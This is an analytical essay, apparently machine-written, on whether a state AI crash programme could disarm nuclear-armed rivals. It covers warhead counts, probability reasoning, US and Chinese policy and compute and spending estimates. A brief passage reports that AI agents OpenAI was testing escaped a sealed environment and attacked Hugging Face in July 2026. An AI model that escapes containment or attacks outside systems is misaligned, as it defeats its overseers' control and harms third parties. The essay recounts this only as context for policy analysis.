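# An AI Manhattan Project: could a state gain sole access to advanced AI and disarm its nuclear-armed rivals?

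## The claim, and the ideas needed to judge it

An AI Manhattan Project is a government crash programme to build the most advanced artificial intelligence before any other country does. The name refers to the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The government might run the work itself or direct private companies to do it, and the term "state project" covers both.

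Some strategists expect that a state AI project could end nuclear deterrence between the great powers. They reason that AI able to do AI research would improve quickly, leaving one country with systems far better than anyone else's. That country would use its AI to develop sensors, weapons and missile defences until it could destroy its rivals' nuclear forces or stop their missiles. It could then threaten Russia or China without fear of nuclear retaliation. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the strongest version of this claim in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series that predicted a government project. In the essay "The Free World Must Prevail", he wrote that a lead of a couple of years would mean "complete dominance", and that a lead of only months could be enough if AI progress became very rapid.

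A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) argues that the winner of the AI race will not rule the world if nuclear deterrence survives advanced AI. If deterrence fails, it argues, countries will take great risks to keep their ability to strike back, regardless of who leads the race. Specialists disagree about which outcome is more likely. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts writers who fear that AI could create opportunities for a disarming strike with Edward Geist of the RAND Corporation, who argues that AI may make military deception more effective and so protect the side that is hiding. Neither group can test its view publicly, because states keep their best sensors and the weak points of their arsenals secret.

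### Terms from the AI debate

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. OpenAI's charter, which LawAI quotes, instead defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. An AGI by the first definition could design a satellite, but people or robots would still have to build and launch it.

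Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes it as a way to speed up all future military innovation, which makes it more than a single new weapon. A rival might find a counter to one new missile, but it would still have to counter whatever the superintelligence invented next.

An intelligence explosion is rapid, self-reinforcing progress that occurs when AI does the research that improves AI, so that each better system speeds up work on the next. Progress accelerates only if each improvement speeds up research more than the growing difficulty of the next improvement slows it down. Otherwise, AI still helps its developers but doesn't cause an intelligence explosion.

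A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on every rival. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of advantage that the term can cover. Under "subnuclear dominance", a state subdues its adversaries with cyberweapons or drones while their nuclear deterrents still work. Under a "strategic monopoly", the nuclear balance collapses and rivals are at the leader's mercy. The claim that a state could disarm its nuclear-armed rivals is about strategic monopoly, so evidence that AI would help a country win conventional wars does not establish it.

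Even a state with a strategic monopoly might not be able to make its rivals obey. In March 2026, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, that the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" combines several different things. The United States had overwhelming technical superiority over North Vietnam and the Taliban and lost to both. The comparison is loose, because neither opponent faced the threat of nuclear destruction, but it shows that a military lead doesn't guarantee political control.

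### How nuclear deterrence works

Deterrence means persuading an adversary that an action would do it more harm than good. Between nuclear powers, deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with devastating force after absorbing a nuclear attack. When both sides have it, attacking first is suicidal, a condition strategists call mutual assured destruction. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) treat mutual assured destruction as a central reason the United States and the Soviet Union never fought a total war.

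A state's second strike depends on how many of its weapons would survive an attack. Even one undetected submarine gives a state a modest second strike, which thousands of warheads would not if an enemy could destroy them all on the ground. This is why economic superiority gives a state less leverage over nuclear-armed rivals than one might expect. Winter-Levy pointed out to 80,000 Hours that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and that the United States and South Korea together have a thousandfold economic advantage over North Korea. Yet the United States can't force either rival to give way on the matters that country cares about most. If AI made its owner vastly richer but left rival arsenals intact, the same limit would probably apply.

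Counterforce means attacking an enemy's nuclear forces rather than its cities. A disarming strike, which the older literature calls a "splendid first strike", is a counterforce attack that leaves the victim unable to retaliate seriously. Winter-Levy and his co-author Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, see three ways to prevent a second strike. An attacker could destroy the victim's weapons. It could disable the nuclear command system, meaning the sensors, command posts and communications through which leaders detect an attack and order a response. Or it could build missile defences good enough to stop the retaliation in flight. An attacker could also combine these methods, using interceptors to stop weapons that survived the strike.

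Experts disagree about how complete the success must be. Most academic theorists hold that destroying 90% of a large arsenal achieves nothing useful, since the remaining tenth would still devastate the attacker. American policy has long favoured damage limitation, which aims to reduce the harm from retaliation rather than eliminate it. Its supporters see a real difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. An analyst who says that AI "breaks deterrence" should say how many warheads would still get through, because a force that limits damage is far easier to build than one that fully disarms a rival.

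### The forces an attacker would have to disarm

The most widely used public counts come from a team at the Federation of American Scientists, whose members also write the nuclear chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that nine states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026. Of these, 9,745 were in military stockpiles, and the rest were retired weapons awaiting dismantlement. About 4,012 were deployed, meaning mounted on missiles or held at bases with operational forces. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a page since updated for 2026, gives 3,912 deployed warheads, but it counts only strategic weapons and leaves out about 100 American bombs in Europe.

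The table shows the SIPRI estimates by country. For China it adds up the launchers that SIPRI lists by missile type.

| Country | Military stockpile | Deployed | Main forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 | 324 intercontinental missiles, in silos and on mobile launchers; 13 missile submarines; 60 bombers |
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 | 400 intercontinental missiles, all in silos; 14 missile submarines; 65 bombers |
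| China | 620 | about 34 | 343 silo and 132 mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles; 300 mobile launchers for shorter-range missiles, a third of them with a nuclear role; 6 missile submarines; 20 bombers |
| France | 290 | 280 | 4 missile submarines; 50 fighter aircraft |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 120 | 4 missile submarines |
| India | 190 | about 12 | 88 land-based launchers; 48 aircraft; a small submarine force |
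| Pakistan | 170 | 0 | 126 land-based launchers; 36 aircraft |
| Israel | 90 | 0 | Undisclosed |
| North Korea | 60 | 0 | Land-based missiles of short to intercontinental range |

Silos are reinforced underground shafts that hold missiles. An attacker knows where they are, but needs close to a direct hit to destroy one. Silo missiles can also launch quickly, which allows the defender to fire them after sensors detect an attack and before it lands. This is called launch on warning.

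Mobile launchers are trucks that carry and fire ballistic missiles. They are easy to destroy once found, so they survive by moving and hiding in tunnels, under bridges or beneath netting. Russia and China rely on them heavily. The United States has none, which Winter-Levy attributed to public unease about nuclear missiles on the roads.

Missile submarines are the hardest to find, because seawater blocks radar and modern boats are very quiet. Each one also carries many warheads. Kristensen and Korda estimate that about 704 warheads are spread over the 11 or so Russian submarines out of refit at any one time, or roughly 64 per boat. The American average is about 80. Missing a single submarine could therefore turn a nearly perfect strike into a catastrophe for the attacker. Some boats are in port at any time, though, where they are as exposed as any other ship at a known pier.

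Bombers are based at known airfields and survive an attack only if they take off in time. They add most to a second strike when a crisis builds slowly enough for air forces to disperse them, and least when the attack is a surprise.

China's arsenal is the most likely to have changed by the time a state project produced advanced AI. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) believe that China stores nearly all of its warheads apart from their launchers, which would leave it few weapons ready to fire after a surprise attack. But the Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, many of them at higher readiness. Such forecasts deserve caution. In 1984 the US Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994, but in 2020 the Pentagon still put the total in the low 200s. The present count is also uncertain.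 Kristensen and colleagues can reproduce the Pentagon's figure of over 600 only by assigning up to 160 warheads to newly built silos. Russia's total is steadier. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) reports only a slight rise on the previous year and no sign yet of the large growth in short-range weapons that the Pentagon predicted five years ago.

### What has to go right

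For a state project to end in the disarming of a major nuclear power, eight conditions have to hold.

1. The project speeds AI up. Government money and authority produce advanced AI sooner than private companies would have done alone.
2. AI research feeds on itself, and progress becomes an intelligence explosion.
3. The lead stays in one country. Strategists sometimes call this a localised lead: rivals cannot copy, steal or match the AI in time.
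4. Rivals fail to stop the project. Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to try, and they give the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) to a regime in which states answer any bid for AI dominance with sabotage.
5. The lead becomes fielded weapons. Someone builds, tests and deploys what the AI has designed.
6. The attacker finds the hidden forces, above all submarines and mobile launchers.
7. The attacker blocks retaliation by the weapons that remain, including any that the victim fires on warning.
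8. A leader relies on all this, and either orders the strike or makes a threat that the rival believes.

Suppose an analyst judges each of the eight conditions 70% likely. If the conditions are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.7 to the eighth power, or about 6%. The result is very sensitive to the inputs, rising to 43% at 90% each and falling to 0.4% at 50% each.

The calculation is useful as a check on anyone who finds every step plausible and concludes that the whole story is plausible. As an estimate it can go badly wrong, because the conditions are not independent. The correct rule multiplies conditional probabilities:

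P(all eight) = P(1) × P(2, given 1) × P(3, given 1 and 2) × … × P(8, given 1 to 7)

For example, the estimated chance of finding submarines should be the chance given that an intelligence explosion has already happened and the state that controls it has turned the results into weapons. That may be much higher than the chance an expert on today's sonar would give.

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) describes one cause that could bring about several conditions at once. He argues that disarming strikes have been out of reach chiefly because of their cost, and that AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to about a tenth by the mid-2030s. Cheap engineering labour would then help with radar satellites, underwater drones and interceptors. He may be too optimistic about how fast factories and test programmes can move, but his point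 about a shared cause would hold even if the change came later.

A second calculation assumes an even chance that AI proves extremely powerful, making each condition 95% likely, and an even chance that it proves less so, making each 45% likely. Each condition is still 70% likely on average, but the chance that all eight hold is now about 33%, more than five times the first answer, because the conditions share a cause. Nearly all of that 33% comes from the case in which AI is extremely powerful. Most of the disagreement between optimists and sceptics about a disarming strike could therefore come from a single disagreement about how powerful AI will become.

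Dividing the same task into more conditions can also lower the estimate. Pimpale breaks the strike itself into six requirements: suppressing launch on warning, destroying submarines, destroying mobile launchers, destroying silos, intercepting surviving missiles and overcoming the taboo on nuclear use. Replacing the last three conditions above with these six, at 70% each, lowers the total from 6% to 2%, even though nothing about the world has changed. An analyst who splits a 70% step into two independent halves has to give each half about 84% to keep the same overall probability. Some steps can also substitute for one another. The better the attacker's missile defence, the fewer hidden weapons it has to find, so requiring full success at both understates the odds.

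Dependence can also lower the odds. A country that fills the oceans with sensors and builds thousands of interceptors improves its chance of blocking retaliation, but rivals can see the construction and have years to respond by building more warheads, hiding their weapons better or sabotaging the project. Winter-Levy contrasted this with AI that only analyses intelligence a state already collects, which rivals might never notice. This leaves rivals less time to react, but it also gives the attacker less new hardware to strike with.

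## Deciding what kind of project is being proposed

People use the phrase "AI Manhattan Project" for at least five different plans, and most of them could not give one country sole access to advanced AI. An assessor can tell the plans apart by asking who owns the models, who may use them, what is kept secret and what the stated goal is.

### Five kinds of project

| Kind of project | Who owns the models | Who may use them | What is secret | Stated goal |
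|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research subsidy | The universities and companies that receive the money | Anyone the owners choose, often the public | Ordinary trade secrets | Better science and a stronger industry |
| Shared computing for laboratories | Usually whoever trains them on the state's machines | Approved researchers, and often the public later | Sensitive government data | Faster research |
| Government security at private firms | The firms | The firms' customers | The trained models' files and the methods behind them | Preventing theft and sabotage |
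| Merger of the leading firms under state direction | A joint venture, or firms under government contract | The state first, and others with its permission | Research, staff and sites, but not the project's existence | Reaching AGI before rivals |
| Secret bid for monopoly | The state, in practice if not in law | The state alone | Everything, including the project's existence | Sole possession, though the state may announce no goal or a false one |

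Subsidies and shared computing can speed up AI research, but the results tend to spread abroad through publications and products. Government security makes a lead harder to steal but leaves firms free to sell what they build. Of the possible state projects, only a merger under state direction or a secret bid for monopoly could plausibly give one government AI that nobody else can use.

Ownership is the easiest thing to check, but it can be misleading. In a discussion of *Soft Nationalization*, their essay on how Washington might come to control AI, the writers stressed that owning the most capable models is not the same as controlling them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes one way a government could gain control without nationalising any company. The Defense Production Act lets the president compel companies to accept defence contracts and direct the supply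 of essential materials and services. A government that used those powers to claim the computing power needed to train leading models might in effect ban everyone else from training them.

A government can also own shares in a company without controlling it. Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* considers public stakes of this kind. The main risk it discusses is that a state with shares in an AI company would regulate that company too gently. This is a real problem, but it has little to do with whether a state could disarm a nuclear-armed rival such as Russia.

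Who may use the models matters more, because a company that sells its best model around the world also lets rivals learn from it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China concluded in a joint report that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that developers allegedly used fraudulent accounts to collect the models' outputs and then trained their own systems on them.

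Suppose one government spends $100 billion on data centres that universities and companies share, and another spends $5 billion but forbids its leading firms to sell their best models to anyone but the state. The second project is much closer to a bid for monopoly, so ranking the two by budget would put them in the wrong order.

If a project has several member governments, it also matters whether all of them would have real access to the models. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* considers a coalition of democracies, including the United States, that would jointly sponsor and oversee the work. If every member had that access, no single country would have the localised lead that the disarmament claim requires, although the coalition as a whole might.

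### Aschenbrenner's case for a state project

Leopold Aschenbrenner expects the leading firms to merge under state direction. He gave his reasons in *IV. The Project*, another of the 2024 *Situational Awareness* essays, and presented his main claim as a prediction rather than a recommendation.

His argument starts from a timetable. He expected that by 2025 or 2026 AI would earn big technology companies more than $100 billion a year and beat people with doctorates at raw problem-solving. Officials in Washington would become frightened around 2026 or 2027. By 2027 or 2028, AI agents would be automating software engineering and other office work, and some form of government project would exist. An intelligence explosion would be under way by 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence would arrive by 2030.

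He expects officials to act once the evidence becomes impossible to ignore. The trigger might be an AI that hacks critical systems by itself, or the discovery that Chinese spies have penetrated the leading laboratories. He compares this to the spring of 2020, when the American government went within weeks from playing down Covid to spending more than 10% of GDP on it.

He then gives four main reasons why the state must take charge:

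1. **Security.** A private company probably cannot keep its models from a determined Chinese intelligence service. Protecting them would take strict vetting, constant monitoring and guarded data centres. He writes that, in a sense, this reason alone is enough to make a government project necessary.
2. **Command.** A chief executive with sole control of superintelligence could overthrow the government. Elected governments already have courts, laws and military traditions that restrain the use of force.
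3. **Safety.** Competing firms would rush through the most dangerous period. A single project with a lead could delay a training run by a few months if its tests gave worrying results.
4. **International order.** Someone would have to build defences against new weapons and stop hostile states from developing their own superintelligence. He thinks only a government could do this.

Aschenbrenner imagines a joint venture between the government, the AI laboratories and the big cloud computing companies. The laboratories and companies would work with the government much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin work with the Pentagon. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, though they would not have to become soldiers. Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and he suggests the Senate should confirm the key officials. Companies would be free to develop civilian uses after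 the initial danger had passed.

The last step is to turn a lead in superintelligence into military superiority. Situational Awareness compares a lead of one to three years with the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War, which it puts at 20 to 30 years of military technology. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Situational Awareness argues that superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, and that the resulting sensors, drones and interceptors could probably defeat even a nuclear deterrent.

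But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the coalition could miss some of its targets without risking nuclear retaliation. Aschenbrenner also cites Iran's 2024 missile attack on Israel, in which the defenders reportedly stopped 99% of the missiles. If Russia fired all 1,796 of its deployed warheads at a defence that effective, about 18 would still get through.

Once an American victory in the race was certain, Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal rather than attempt a disarming strike. The United States would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to interfere in China's affairs, and China would accept limits on its own AI. He also wants Britain, Japan, South Korea and NATO allies inside the project. By the four questions, his plan is a merger under state direction. It would become a bid for monopoly only if the government kept the results from its allies or concealed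 the project.

Not all four of his reasons require a merger. Someone convinced by the security argument could ask the government only to guard private laboratories. Even *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which claims that Chinese intelligence has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American laboratory, warns that a national project would be hard to set up and secure. The argument about command calls for more than guards, because guarding a laboratory does not limit its chief executive's power.

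### Why a takeover is not inevitable

Aschenbrenner wrote that the project is inevitable in some form. That prediction is hard to test, because he would count anything from defence contracts to nationalisation. It would be much more likely to be wrong if only a merger or a monopoly counted.

*Soft Nationalization* gives the main reason for doubt, which is that AI has more than $1 trillion of private funding, tens of thousands of participants and effects throughout the economy. Nuclear research had none of these when the government took it over. The essay therefore predicts that Washington will add controls gradually as its security concerns grow. These controls could still give the state a great deal of power, but they would probably leave several companies competing and selling to the public.

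Another objection is that predicting a race could help to cause one. *Against Aschenbrenner* draws on securitisation theory, which studies how leaders and writers turn an issue into a security emergency by describing it as one. If influential people persuade officials that a race is unavoidable, the officials may start it. Political choices could therefore still change the outcome, although this objection doesn't show that the forecast is wrong.

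Events in 2026 provide a partial test. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a sealed computing environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. This was close to the kind of alarming demonstration Aschenbrenner had in mind. By November the government had responded with a voluntary agreement and two coordinating bodies rather than a takeover.

That is only weak evidence against him, because he also predicted that officials would be late and clumsy. Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about atomic bombs in August 1939, and the United States launched a full-scale effort in December 1941, 28 months later. During that time, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for a $6,000 grant. The same delay after the Hugging Face attack would last until November 2028.

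### Where the nuclear analogy misleads

In September 2026 Rebecca Gibbons, a scholar of nuclear policy, wrote in War on the Rocks that comparing AI to nuclear weapons is useful as a warning about concentrated power. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the heads of a few AI companies similarly decide on their own whether to release models that could do great harm. But voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an illegal order, while company executives answer mainly to investors.

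Aschenbrenner uses almost the same contrast to argue for a state project, whereas Gibbons concludes that AI companies need oversight and regulation. They disagree about whether outside rules can restrain a company that holds a very powerful system. If such rules can, the argument about command no longer makes a merger necessary.

Gibbons' other comparison is about "surety", the Pentagon's term for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under positive control. Governments guard their warheads and build in safeguards against unauthorised use, whereas AI companies make money by distributing their products as widely as possible. A state that wanted to control AI as strictly as nuclear weapons would have to restrict those sales, losing revenue that now helps pay for the research. She also doubts that such control is achievable, given how OpenAI's agents behaved in July.

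An October 2026 commentary in Mint calls the two efforts "polar opposites" because the American government started the bomb project, supervised it and understood the science, while private companies built today's AI. A government that took over now would have to learn about the technology from the people it was trying to direct.

In *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered*, from his AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball questions whether a weapons programme is the right model for AGI. He asks whether AGI will be more like electricity or the computer, which modern armies need but do not regard as weapons in themselves. This is a good argument against treating AGI like a bomb that will be finished on a particular date. But a general technology could still upset the nuclear balance if one country used it to invent weapons much faster than everyone else.

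### What the American government has done

The official idea of an AI Manhattan Project dates from November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It defined AGI as AI that would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to superintelligence. The commission asked Congress for long-term contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and for a "DX rating", the highest priority in the defence supply system, on the goods the project needed.

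Ball explains that a DX rating would give the government priority for chips, electrical transformers and anything else it considered necessary, but would not let it seize private property. He found no explanation of the plan anywhere else in the commission's nearly 800-page report. The commission did not say whether the companies would merge, who would choose between their technical approaches, whether foreign researchers could take part or whether the public could use the result. The plan's goal was to win a race, but an analyst who cites it as official support for a secret monopoly is making assumptions about ownership, use and secrecy that the commission did not state.

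The commission has since emphasised other things. Its top recommendation in 2025 was a new agency to combine the government's economic powers, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. It also wanted a large national initiative, this time for quantum technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). The 2026 report makes 30 recommendations and concentrates on AI, chips and data security, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (November 2026).

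Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. He was describing a competition already under way among private companies, and the name did not change who owned the models or who could use them.

The Genesis Mission has more substance. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025 and compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The order directs the Department of Energy to connect its laboratories' supercomputers with federal scientific data, so that researchers can train AI for science and automate experiments. The department, which also runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, would gain experience that a later state project could use. But the mission does not put the leading AI companies under government direction.

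In September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies signed a White House accord on what the administration calls "Super Intelligence". Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and says it would in effect let the industry police itself. The companies keep their models and their customers, so the accord counts as fairly light regulation.

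American officials who refer to "superintelligence" may now mean ordinary AI, such as a chatbot. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) reports that an executive order of 29 September directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in many official documents.

Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. Its other members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. The force coordinates federal policy, consults companies and the public, and reviews how the government learns about AI accidents and hacks. It has 120 days to report on risks, opportunities and the government's role, so the report is due in early February 2027 if the period began with the announcement. Clayton said that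 "the risk of not being first is high", so being first is part of the stated goal. But Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes that the force will not work as a research laboratory. It has no models of its own, and companies can still sell theirs.

The Justice Department added its own task force in November. It coordinates investigations, recommends enforcement priorities and acts as the department's contact with Clayton's group, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Attorney General Todd Blanche said that "American innovators" would continue to drive development, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Protecting American AI from foreign misuse could be a step towards government security at private firms, but it is still far from a merger, which would also need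 a lot of money from Congress.

The February report is therefore the next document to check. A recommendation to guard the laboratories would be a modest change, but one to pool their chips or restrict who may buy their best models would move the United States towards a state project.

### What is known about China

China's government supports AI heavily, but the public evidence does not show a secret state programme to build AGI. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee found that state policy and capital support the spread of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. The committees see this as a deliberate plan to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. That may well threaten American companies, but it is nearly the opposite of seeking a monopoly, since a state that wants sole access to its best AI does not encourage foreigners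 to download it. However, China could release some models while keeping better ones to itself.

Beijing is also organising data. Mike Kuiken, vice-chair of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, told Reuters in August 2026 that China had spent five years combining and refining data and supplying it to the organisations that need it, in an interview relayed by the Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha) in *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026). By November China had opened a state-owned National Data Group, according to the commission's *All Announcements*. Both steps would help an AGI programme, but would equally help factories, banks and hospitals.

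The Chinese military wants Nvidia's most advanced chips for its AI, according to a US commission's 2026 findings, reported in UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI*. Armies can use such chips for many purposes, including target recognition and logistics, so this is evidence of military AI but not of a project to reach AGI first.

The sources have their own weaknesses. The House committees and the commission both favour tougher policies towards China, and their access is limited. When Kuiken led the commission's first visit to China in seven years in July 2026, he complained that he could not get many of the meetings he wanted. Aschenbrenner argues that the United States should assume an all-out Chinese effort, which may be prudent for planning but is not evidence of such an effort.

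Fear of a German bomb helped start the original Manhattan Project, though the US government could only guess at Germany's progress. In late 1944, Allied investigators found that Germany was nowhere near building a bomb. Gibbons recalls that Einstein later called signing the letter to Roosevelt his biggest regret.

How much should the lack of evidence reassure an assessor? Suppose she begins with a 20% chance that China has a secret AGI programme, and thinks there is a 60% chance that public sources would have revealed one by now. Finding nothing should lower her estimate to about 9%:

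(0.2 × 0.4) ÷ (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8) ≈ 0.09

If she thinks public sources would have had a 20% chance of revealing it, her estimate falls only to about 17%. Most of the argument should therefore be about how well China could hide such a programme. The same reasoning applies to the United States, which kept the first Manhattan Project secret from most of Congress and from the vice-president.

A large AI project would be hard to hide completely, because it needs huge data centres and well-known researchers. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb when papers on nuclear fission disappeared from American journals. Equivalent signs today would be that leading Chinese researchers stop publishing, chips move from many companies to one closed site, and strong open-weight models are no longer released. In November 2026 the commission reported that China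 had proposed limits on exports of its most advanced models. The limits could be an early move towards exclusive access, or just give Beijing something to bargain with in trade disputes. If Chinese companies can still sell those models freely at home, the second explanation is more likely.

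## Estimating what a state could add to private spending

The first condition for disarming a rival is that the state project speeds up AI. In 1942 the American government could speed up the atomic bomb by paying for it, because no company would have done so. Companies now spend several times more on AI each year than the Manhattan Project cost at its peak. A state project would therefore have to save time mainly by using competing companies' chips together on one system.

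### From a budget to a training run

Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks the chips, money and electricity behind AI. Its newsletter article *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimated the largest training run that a national project could complete by the end of 2027. A training run is the long computation that produces a model, and its size is the number of arithmetic operations it takes.

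1. At its peak the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of American GDP, which would be about $122 billion a year today. NASA received about 0.8% at the peak of the Apollo programme, or about $244 billion. Berg and Ho use the larger sum and assume three years of spending.
2. They assume that 80% of the money buys hardware. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip, performs about 22 billion operations per second for each dollar of its price, and they expect that figure to improve by 30% a year.
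3. The chips work on a single model for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. They reach 40% of their top speed, and a less precise number format doubles their output.

The result is about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations:

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹

Berg and Ho then check this against Nvidia's sales. If American buyers kept increasing their purchases on trend, they would spend about $230 billion a year on hardware and own computing power equal to 27 million H100s. Running all of it for 100 days would give about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. The headline estimate of 2 × 10²⁹ lies between the two results and is about 500 times the largest run known in mid-2025.

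The second method includes no government money. It counts the chips that private buyers would have bought anyway and assumes that one project can use them all. Adding an Apollo-sized budget to those 27 million chips would make it a different and much more expensive project. Even in 2025, then, the estimate mostly showed what a state could gain by combining chips.

Berg and Ho thought the project would put training about two years ahead of schedule. Newer figures suggest a smaller gain. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI. Training compute is growing fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's dashboard *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026), so it doubles every 5.2 months. At that rate, the largest run would reach about 3 × 10²⁸ operations by the end of 2027. The project's run would be seven times larger, a lead of about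 15 months. A project that started now would also miss the 2027 date, because the budget assumed three years of buying.

### The electricity

Berg and Ho calculate that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, compared with New York City's average of 5.7. The true figure is probably at least double. At the power draw they assume for an H100 server, that many chips and their cooling would need about 38 gigawatts, and expected efficiency gains would cut this to roughly 18. They seem to reach 7.4 by assuming that a chip working at 40% of its top speed draws only 40% of its maximum power, but chips draw a lot of power even while they wait for data.

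OpenAI's computers provide a check. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with 1.9 gigawatts of capacity. At that ratio, 27 million H100-equivalents would need about 30 gigawatts, or about 15 if chips became more efficient for two more years at the rate Berg and Ho assume.

They concluded that gas plants already planned for 2027, with a capacity of 8.8 gigawatts, could supply the whole project. If the project needs 15 gigawatts or more, those plants would supply less than 60% of its power. It could spread its training over several sites, though this makes the engineering harder. A single site would be far larger than anything companies are building. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to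 have 3.7 million by January 2028.

### How much companies already spend

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft expect combined capital spending of $720–740 billion in 2026, according to company guidance collected in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). As a share of GDP, that is about six times the Manhattan Project's peak and three times NASA's.

| Spending | Dollars a year | Share of American GDP |
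|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project at its peak | $122 billion | 0.4% |
| NASA at the peak of Apollo | $244 billion | 0.8% |
| Four companies' plans for 2026 | $720–740 billion | about 2.4% |
| All AI capital spending, 2026 rate | nearly $1 trillion | about 3% |

The comparison is rough because the four companies spend this money around the world and not all of it goes to AI. Amazon, for example, also builds warehouses. Even if only half of it went to AI in the United States, it would still be about one and a half times the Apollo share. The last row comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which covers more companies.

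Private spending has grown faster than even Leopold Aschenbrenner expected. In 2024, *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*, forecast about $500 billion of AI investment worldwide in 2026. It also put the Manhattan Project and Apollo at 0.4% of GDP each, whereas Berg and Ho's higher figure for Apollo covers NASA's whole budget.

If Congress added $244 billion a year to the four companies' spending, the total would rise by a third. If that bought every developer a third more computing power, they would reach each new size of training run only about two months sooner. The gain would probably be smaller, because chips are scarce and some of the money would push up their price. Epoch AI reports that the hourly cost of renting AI chips had already risen by about 30% in 2026. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because suppliers delivered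 capacity late, a delay that more money might not have fixed.

Public money would matter more if private investors lost confidence. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* cites Financial Times figures showing that Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together spent $45.2 billion more than they took in during the third quarter of 2026, compared with a surplus of $36.4 billion a year earlier. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) cites a Bank of America estimate that the big data-centre companies could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027 and run a cash deficit of about $163 billion. A government could cover a gap of that size for less than the Apollo share. That would prevent a slowdown but would not put the country ahead of the present trend.

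### What a merger would gain

If one firm holds a quarter of the usable chips, merging it with all the others gives the project four times as many chips as that firm had. Training compute doubles every 5.2 months, so a fourfold gain equals two doublings, or about 10 months of growth. The gain happens only once, because after the merger the project has to buy new chips like anyone else.

Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025 allow a more realistic calculation. OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta Superintelligence Labs 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.62 million. OpenAI therefore held 28% of the five developers' total, although the estimates are uncertain enough that DeepMind may have had more.

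| What the project combines | Gain over OpenAI alone | Time gained at the present growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| The five laboratories' chips, still serving customers | 3.5 times | 9 months |
| The same chips, all moved to research and training | 7 times | 15 months |
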